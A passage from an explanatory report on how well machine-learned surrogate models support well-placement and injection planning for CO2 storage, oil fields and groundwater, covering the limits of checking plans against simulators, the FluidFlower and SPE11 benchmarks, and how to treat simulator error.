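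They propose a better surrogate for this kind of search. Swapping the labels of two injection wells changes nothing physically, but a standard Gaussian process treats the two lists of coordinates as different plans and has to learn about each separately. The new version compares the wells as unordered groups. It also compares the distances and directions between injection and production wells, because two layouts can have similar groups but position them differently relative to each other.

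Fotias and Gaganis repeated the search seven times with each of six surrogates. The objective was net present value minus penalties for problems such as producing the injected gas again. The new surrogate had an average final score of 0.387, compared with 0.372 for the standard Gaussian process and 0.385 for the best of the other methods. They accept that differences of this size do not establish that their method is better than any particular alternative.

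The average final score with the weakest of the six surrogates was only about 7% lower than with the best, and the simulator still calculated the value of every plan.

Fotias and Gaganis give a failed plan a score below that of the worst working plan so far, so the Gaussian process learns to avoid similar plans. They also move each proposed well to a permitted grid cell before simulating it, so the simulated plan is one an operator could drill. They had hoped to include the Smeaheia site, but the simulator was too unstable there for a reliable comparison. A search on a surrogate of that site would have run without this problem, and the instability might have appeared only when someone tried to simulate the recommended plan.

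### Groundwater plans and their limits

Groundwater engineers must meet limits at many locations at once. In a coastal aquifer, pumping more fresh water draws seawater inland, so the plan that supplies the most water has some wells right at the salinity limit. In a clean-up, engineers pump out polluted water and treat it, and the cheapest plan only just brings the remaining pollution below the legal concentration.

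Suppose a plan must keep chloride below 250 milligrams per litre at ten wells, and a search using a surrogate finds a plan with predicted chloride exactly at that limit in all ten. If the surrogate's errors average zero and are independent, each well has an even chance of exceeding the limit in the simulator, and the chance that all ten comply is about one in 1,000. Adding a margin that gives each well a 95% chance of complying raises the chance for the whole plan to only 60%. Raising that to 95% requires a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations of the surrogate's error at each well, instead of 1.6. If the standard deviation is 20 milligrams per litre, the plan must aim for 199 instead of 217, which means pumping less.

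The true odds are probably better than this, because errors at neighbouring wells are likely to be correlated. But salinity can rise sharply once seawater reaches a well, and a smooth surrogate fitted to a few runs may miss the jump altogether.

Refitting the surrogate during the search, with simulator runs near the limits, improves its accuracy where the plan will end up. Christelis and Mantoglou used an adaptive approach of this kind for coastal pumping in 2016. The final plan still needs a simulator run at its exact pumping rates, because a small increase at one well can push another over the limit.

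Asher and colleagues are less critical of data-driven surrogates when an operator only has to set the pumping rates of a few existing wells, because there are few inputs and most of the drawbacks they list matter little. They call such surrogates the obvious choice for decisions that need very fast answers. They warn most strongly about using them to estimate an aquifer's unknown properties from measurements, which can involve far more inputs.

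### How far the sample can be trusted

Six subsurface studies in this report used a surrogate to search for a plan, and all six then ran at least some of the results in the simulator. They are the studies by Ng and colleagues, Amiri and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues, the study of well-pressure schedules, and two studies by Tang and Durlofsky. If the six were a random sample of such studies, we could be 95% confident that more than about 61% of them run at least some results in the simulator.

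The published studies are not a random sample. Most come from universities and use test reservoirs, and operators seldom publish how they check their own plans. A team whose recommended plan failed in the simulator may also be less likely to publish, or may improve the surrogate first and report only the second attempt. McGreivy and Hakim found reporting biases in research on machine learning for fluid flow, and there is no obvious reason for reservoir studies to be free of them.

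One study is enough to show that a published gain can differ from the simulator's by two percentage points, or that a close match can come from a plan that nearly repeats a training run. The sample cannot show how often either happens. To estimate that, someone would have to go through every relevant paper in a few journals and record whether the team re-ran the plan, gave the sign of the error and checked every limit. The underlying concern dates back to at least 2009 in the oil industry, when D. I. Zubarev weighed the pros and cons of replacing full reservoir simulation with surrogates.

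| Study | What the surrogate predicts | Training runs | Held-out error | Plans run in the simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Liquid production, its water share and water injection over time | 100 optimised plans for each local surrogate, after a first set of widely spread plans | 2.3–3.0% for liquid production, on ten runs | All 200 final plans from each search method | Value mostly within 3%; best plan overrated by 0.4% |
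| Amiri and colleagues | Pressure and saturation in each cell | 7 | 0.05–0.08 bar on average, on one run; saturation off by 0.2–0.3 in places | The recommended plan | Close match, but the plan nearly repeats a training run |
| Bai and colleagues | Storage measures and the next state of the reservoir | 40–360 | Mean squared error of 0.0014 for one network on the largest dataset | Some plans | Steadier pressure than a rival's plans; source of the main scores unclear |
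| Chandra and colleagues | Gas mass, saturation and pressure over 1,000 years | 10,330 | R² above 0.97 for pressure at selected points, on 2,593 runs | No plan to run | Suited to screening sites |
| Fotias and Gaganis | Project value less penalties | 3 at the start, 20 more during the search | Not needed to score the plans | Every plan considered for selection | Final value known from the simulator |

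## What agreement with the simulator does not show

None of these subsurface studies compares a plan with measurements from a real site. They use the simulator as the reference, as do nearly all the tests described so far. A surrogate fitted to a simulator also reproduces the simulator's errors, so it can match the simulator almost perfectly and still recommend a bad plan.

### Errors that the surrogate copies

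Some of the simulator's error is numerical. Carbon dioxide slowly dissolves in the water beneath it, and the mixture is heavier than plain water, so it sinks in narrow fingers. Plain water rises to replace it, which speeds up the dissolving. If the simulator's cells are too large to resolve the fingers, it calculates the wrong dissolution rate. *The FluidFlower International Benchmark Study* (Flemisch, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which gas dissolved in bursts, each time the boundary between gas and water lined up with the edge of a row of cells. A surrogate fitted to such runs would reproduce these numerical errors and score well against the simulator.

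A finer grid doesn't fix missing physics. Han and Durlofsky's simulator, for example, leaves out rock deformation. In a real formation, rising pressure can make a fault slip and open a path for the gas. If the simulator gives the fault a fixed permeability, injecting beside it carries no such risk in the simulation, so a search could easily place a well there.

The geology may also be wrong. Suppose a narrow channel of sand cuts through the caprock, but no well has hit it and none of the operator's 50 realisations includes it. Every run then shows the gas staying below the caprock. Adding more realisations won't reveal the channel if they all come from the same incomplete description.

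Neither a held-out test nor a re-run check can reveal errors in the simulator itself, so engineers have to compare simulators with one another or with an experiment.

### Forecasting an experiment in advance

The FluidFlower is a glass-walled tank at the University of Bergen. It is 2.8 metres long, 1.5 metres high and 2 to 3 centimetres thick, according to *Performance of an open-source image-based history matching framework for CO2 storage* (2025). The experimenters filled it with layers of six kinds of sand, including fine-sand barriers and three fault-like structures, and saturated the sand with water. They injected carbon dioxide through two ports for five hours and tracked it for five days. They ran the experiment five times between November 2021 and January 2022.

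Nine research groups forecast the outcome using detailed photographs of the layers, measurements of each sand and data from a flow test. They worked for three months without contact with one another or with the experimenters. They then compared forecasts and had another three months to revise them, still without seeing the experimental results.

| Quantity | Final forecasts | Comparison with the experiment |
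|---|---|---|
| Maximum pressure at two sensors | Nearly identical | Within 10 millibar of the measured average |
| Mobile gas in the main storage area after 3 days | 0.5 to 2 g | Mostly too high |
| Dissolved carbon dioxide in the same area after 3 days | Mostly 1 to 4 g | Mostly too low |
| Dissolved carbon dioxide in a second area, reached through a fault, after 3 days | Widely spread | Median close to the measured average |
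| Carbon dioxide in the seal above the main area after 5 days | Widely spread | Median about half the measured average |

The total injected was about 8.5 grams, so the forecasts of mobile gas differed by more than a sixth of that. The experiment was much more repeatable. Flemisch and colleagues measured how much mass one would have to move, and how far, to turn one map of the carbon dioxide into another. The five experimental runs were within 50 gram-centimetres of each other, and about half the forecasts were within about 100 gram-centimetres of the experiment. They conclude that the standard flow equations describe the process adequately, and attribute much of the spread among the forecasts to grid resolution and to choices such as how much carbon dioxide the water can dissolve.

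The groups were also too confident. Each gave a range for its forecasts, with a 10% chance of the true value falling below it and a 10% chance of it falling above. Even after the groups had discussed each other's results for three months, their ranges did not overlap for most quantities, so at most one group's range could contain the true value.

One group wrongly forecast that the gas would rise almost straight through the fine-sand barriers. The group had got similar results from two different programs, but that agreement could not rule out an error common to both. A surrogate fitted to either program would have agreed with both. The study could not establish the cause of the error, but possibilities include a misread layer geometry and too little contrast between the sands.

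A real site is harder to forecast in that an operator has to infer the layers from seismic surveys and a few wells, whereas the FluidFlower groups could see them in photographs.

### Eighteen teams and one specification

*Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) compared simulators on a larger scale, without an experiment as the reference. The project, SPE11, was the 11th in a series run by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. It specified the rock, fluids, wells and injection schedule for three cases: a laboratory tank, a vertical slice of a storage site 8.4 kilometres wide, and a full three-dimensional site. In the two field cases, injection lasts 50 years and the simulation covers 1,000. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 supplied valid results. They reported up to 13 quantities over time, including pressure at two points and the amounts of mobile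 and dissolved gas, as well as eight kinds of map.

The teams agreed on some of the most important questions. In the three-dimensional case, all found that at most 1% of the gas would enter the seal. But their results for several other quantities commonly differed by a factor of two to three, even among teams using the same grid. In the vertical slice, for instance, most estimates of the free gas reaching a second storage unit varied by that much. In three dimensions, only two teams reported any gas there, and one of them had placed a well 100 metres too high, which may have contributed to its result.

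To find the causes, Nordbotten and colleagues combined the differences in many quantities into one distance between each pair of submissions. A distance of 1 means that the two differ by the median amount on every quantity. These are the results for the vertical slice:

| Submissions compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| All pairs, on average | 1.31 |
| Pairs with the standard grid and methods, on average | 0.89 |
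| Same team, grid up to twice as fine in each direction, on average | 0.50 |
| Same team, two simulators (two teams) | 0.62 and 0.91 |
| Different teams, same simulator (four pairs) | 0.62 to 1.20 |

Changing the team affected results about as much as changing the software, although the last two rows contain few pairs and the 1.20 partly reflects a known mistake in one team's set-up. Refining the grid did not bring teams' results closer together either. Three teams' results were 0.48 apart on the standard grid and 0.66 apart on a finer one. Mistakes were also common, and 80% of the data in the comparison had needed an update or correction after the original deadline.

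An operator usually trains a surrogate on one team's simulator, set up in one way. The surrogate could match that simulator to within 2% even if another competent team, given the same specification, would have set up a simulator that predicted twice as much gas in the second storage unit.

Pressure at one point in the vertical slice mostly varied by 1 to 2 MPa between SPE11 submissions. If the operator in the running example treats a 2 MPa spread as four standard deviations, the simulator's pressure error has a standard deviation of 0.5 MPa, the same as the surrogate's. Plan C, which came out 0.5 MPa below the limit in the simulator, then has about a 16% chance of exceeding it in the field. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a margin of 0.82 MPa, even after the re-run. Measuring the initial pressure at the site could remove part of this error. However, the SPE11 teams all had the same map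 of the rock, so the spread in their results doesn't include uncertainty about the geology.

### Is a more accurate surrogate still worth having?

If the simulator's error is much larger than the surrogate's, improving the surrogate may seem pointless. Suppose the simulator's forecast of a plan's value has an error of 10% and the surrogate adds 2%. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the total error is √(10² + 2²) = 10.2%. Halving the surrogate's error lowers the total only to 10.05%, while reducing the simulator's error from 10% to 9% lowers it to 9.2%. On this argument, the operator should spend money on field data rather than on the surrogate.

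The simulator's error matters less when choosing between plans than when forecasting the value of one plan, because much of it cancels in the comparison, as shared surrogate errors do. Sepúlveda and Doherty (2015) measured this in *Uncertainty Analysis of a Groundwater Flow Model in East-Central Florida*, using 204 versions of an aquifer model that all fitted the available data acceptably. Across the observation wells, the predicted water level had an average standard deviation of 0.56 feet for 1999 and 0.61 feet for 2035, when pumping would be 46% higher. The predicted change between the two years had an average standard deviation of only 0.17 feet. These averages imply a correlation of about 0.96 between the two years' predictions.

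With the same correlation between two injection plans, the earlier formula s√(2(1 − r)) gives a simulator error of 10·√(2 × 0.04) = 2.8% for the difference between them, instead of 10%. The surrogate's errors, if they are independent, grow from 2% to 2.8%:

| Forecast | Simulator's error | Surrogate's error | Total | Total after halving the surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one plan | 10% | 2% | 10.2% | 10.05% |
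| Difference between two plans | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

The surrogate therefore contributes half of the variance in the comparison, so it is worth improving. The correlation of 0.96 may be too high for plans with wells in different places, since one plan may depend on a fault that the other avoids. The correlation also reflects only uncertainty about the aquifer's properties and recharge, not physics that every version of the model leaves out.

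The search can also exploit errors in both models. With a correlation of 0.96, the part of the simulator's error that varies between plans has a standard deviation of 2%, the same as the surrogate's error. In the running example, the surrogate predicts that its best plan is worth 17.5% more than average, and the simulator gives 15.0%. If the simulator's plan-specific errors are independent of the true values, the expected figure in the field is only 12.6%, because the search also favours plans whose value the simulator overestimates. The re-run check reveals the drop from 17.5% to 15.0%, but not the further drop to 12.6%. A perfect surrogate would find a plan worth 13.6% more than average in the field, so the surrogate's errors cost the operator about $5 million.

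Systematic errors add directly rather than in quadrature. If the simulator overstates a plan's value by 10% and the surrogate adds another 2%, the total overstatement is 12%. A small bias also matters more to a company with many sites. Over 25 sites, independent simulator errors of 10% per site shrink to 2% in the average, but a surrogate bias of 2% at every site remains 2%.

The operator therefore needs different error tolerances for different uses. For choosing between plans, it makes sense to compare the surrogate's error with the simulator's error in the predicted difference between them. For a pressure limit or a revenue forecast, the simulator's errors do not cancel, so a better simulator may be worth more than a better surrogate.

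### Adding the simulator's error to the model

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to estimate a simulator's error from field measurements. In the notation of *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), slightly simplified, a measurement is

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x is what the engineer controls, such as the injection rate, and θ is a set of unknown properties, such as the permeability. The simulator's output is η, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ is the difference between the simulator and reality that remains even with the best θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled δ as a Gaussian process and estimated it together with θ. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) explains that a surrogate can replace the simulator in this calculation when the simulator is slow. The method can then account for both the surrogate's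 error in approximating the simulator and the simulator's discrepancy from reality.

Telling θ and δ apart is difficult. Suppose the measured pressure rises by 12 MPa for every million tonnes injected per year, while the simulator gives 10. The engineer can keep the permeability θ and add a discrepancy δ of 2 MPa per million tonnes, or lower the permeability by a sixth and set the discrepancy to zero. Both options fit the measurements equally well at every injection rate, but the choice matters for a new well. Low permeability throughout the formation would raise the pressure there too, but a sealed fault beside the first well might not.

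According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the engineer's prior assumptions about the discrepancy δ can affect the estimate of θ however much data there is. In a 2014 example, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan built prior knowledge about the discrepancy into the Gaussian process. An engineer might know, for instance, that a simulator that leaves out rock deformation is accurate at low pressures.

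Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, point out that the method predicts the physical response more robustly than it estimates θ. In the example, both explanations give the right pressure at rates between those already measured. But a search tends to leave that range, and far from the measurements the estimated discrepancy usually shrinks to zero, so the prediction reverts to that of the uncorrected simulator. Before injection starts, there may be no relevant measurements. The operator then has to assume a size for δ, perhaps using the spread of results in studies such as SPE11 as a rough guide.

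### Adequate for what purpose?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) for testing whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is right, since engineers usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. A model is adequate if people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose. A good fit to past data doesn't make the false assumptions true, and can lead people to trust the model's other results without good reason.

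The standards described earlier also judge a model for a specific use, but Parker's definition adds the user and the method. A surrogate might be adequate for ranking ten plans an engineer drew up but inadequate for a gradient search over the same injection rates, because the search moves toward rates where the surrogate is wrong. It might also be adequate for screening only if someone simulates the shortlist.

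Parker's example is a model that planners used to screen water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. It had to be fast enough to explore many policies within a five-year programme. Nobody could test its long-term forecasts directly, so its developers gathered indirect evidence. They compared it with more complex models and checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins. They also asked experts whether its responses to changes such as altered dikes were plausible.

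The weakness of this approach is its last step, in which the developers judged the model adequate after answering yes to a series of questions. Parker notes that they did not explain why those answers were enough.

### Simple models with honest uncertainty

Some groundwater modellers would question using a detailed simulator as the reference. Doherty and Moore (2019), in *Decision Support Modeling*, think the industry accepts complex models too readily because they look more like the real thing. In their view, a model should be used to test whether a particular bad outcome, such as a spring running dry, can be ruled out. It fails if it leads people to rule out an outcome that could happen, and it is useless if its uncertainty is too wide to rule anything out.

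Avoiding both requires many model runs, first to fit the field data and then to explore the possibilities the data don't rule out. Detailed models are often too slow or unstable for this. Doherty and Moore therefore recommend building a simpler model for each prediction, with an uncertainty range wide enough to cover the errors its simplifications introduce.

They also propose a direct test of whether a bad outcome is possible. The engineer fits the model to the field data, then fits it again with that outcome included as if someone had measured it. If the model can match both only with unrealistic rock properties or a much worse fit to the real data, the engineer can rule out the outcome. If it can match both easily, the outcome remains possible.

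Detail is still valuable for some predictions. If next year's pumping will resemble past pumping, a simple model that fits the record may be enough. But if an outcome depends on features that past measurements do not reveal, such as a connected channel of permeable rock, the model has to represent them. Simplification can also introduce a hidden bias, because fitting the data may push the remaining properties to wrong values that make up for what the model leaves out. The model then fits the data well but may wrongly predict a new situation. PEST's *understanding the problem*, a help page for the model-fitting software that Doherty develops, adds that non-experts may find it harder to relate an abstract model to the real world.

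Suppose a detailed simulator takes two hours per run and a simpler model takes five minutes. In a month, one machine can do 360 runs of the simulator or 8,640 of the simpler model. If a plan fails on 1% of geological realisations, the 360 runs would include about four failures, enough to estimate the probability to within about half its value. If the simpler model had the same failure rate, its runs would include about 86 failures and give an estimate to within 11%. But if its simplifications raise the rate to 3%, its runs would give a precise estimate of 3% instead of 1%.

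A surrogate can approximate the detailed simulator without its long running time, provided that the training runs cover the unusual rock that could cause the bad outcome. It does not correct the simulator's missing physics or a mistaken set-up. Doherty and Moore class surrogates among the models whose parameters may have little connection with real properties. This is acceptable when the future resembles the past, but opening a new storage site is a large change from past conditions.

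### Checking against the field

Once injection starts, the operator can compare predictions with measurements. The fair comparison uses the rates the wells actually injected, which often differ from the plan. It also needs both models. In these invented examples, the surrogate underestimates the pressure at a monitoring well by 1 MPa each time:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pressure (MPa) | 26.4 | 26.4 |
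| Simulator at the actual rates (MPa) | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Surrogate at the actual rates (MPa) | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Model to correct first | simulator | surrogate |

In example 1, refitting the surrogate to the same simulator would not help. The operator has to revise the simulator's rock map or its physics, and then retrain the surrogate.

A good match in the early years is limited evidence of a good match later. In the FluidFlower study, forecasts of mobile gas agreed much better while the gas was spreading than later, when it was mainly dissolving. The forecasts also matched the pressure well but differed on how much gas had dissolved. An operator who cares about how far the gas travels therefore needs to track the gas itself, for example with repeated seismic surveys, as well as the pressure.

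Sepúlveda and Doherty suggest that regulators could allow a project despite uncertain forecasts if the operator monitors it and can respond when a measurement crosses a threshold. Doherty and Moore warn that the response may come too late. If the pressure is rising by 0.1 MPa a month and would keep rising at that rate for three months after a cut in injection, an operator with a limit of 27 MPa has to cut injection by the time the pressure reaches 26.7 MPa.

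Some changes require rechecking the surrogate even when the measurements look fine. A new well changes the pressure around the existing ones in a way that the old training runs don't include. A neighbouring project that injects into the same formation has a similar effect.

Ng and colleagues trained their oil-field networks on one map of the rock, so an updated map requires new training runs. Han and Durlofsky's network takes the map as an input and may still work, but only if the new map resembles those used in training. A fault that appeared in none of those maps would require new runs.

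A finer grid or additional physics changes the reference, so earlier comparisons no longer apply. Even a change in the carbon price matters if the surrogate predicts net present value directly. If it predicts injected amounts instead, the operator can recalculate the income and search again, since a different plan may now be best.

To check whether a change to the simulator matters, the operator can repeat ten of the old training runs in the updated version, including some near the pressure limit, which takes 20 hours. If the results differ from the old ones by more than the tolerance, the surrogate needs new training data. The current plan needs a new simulator run whether or not they do.
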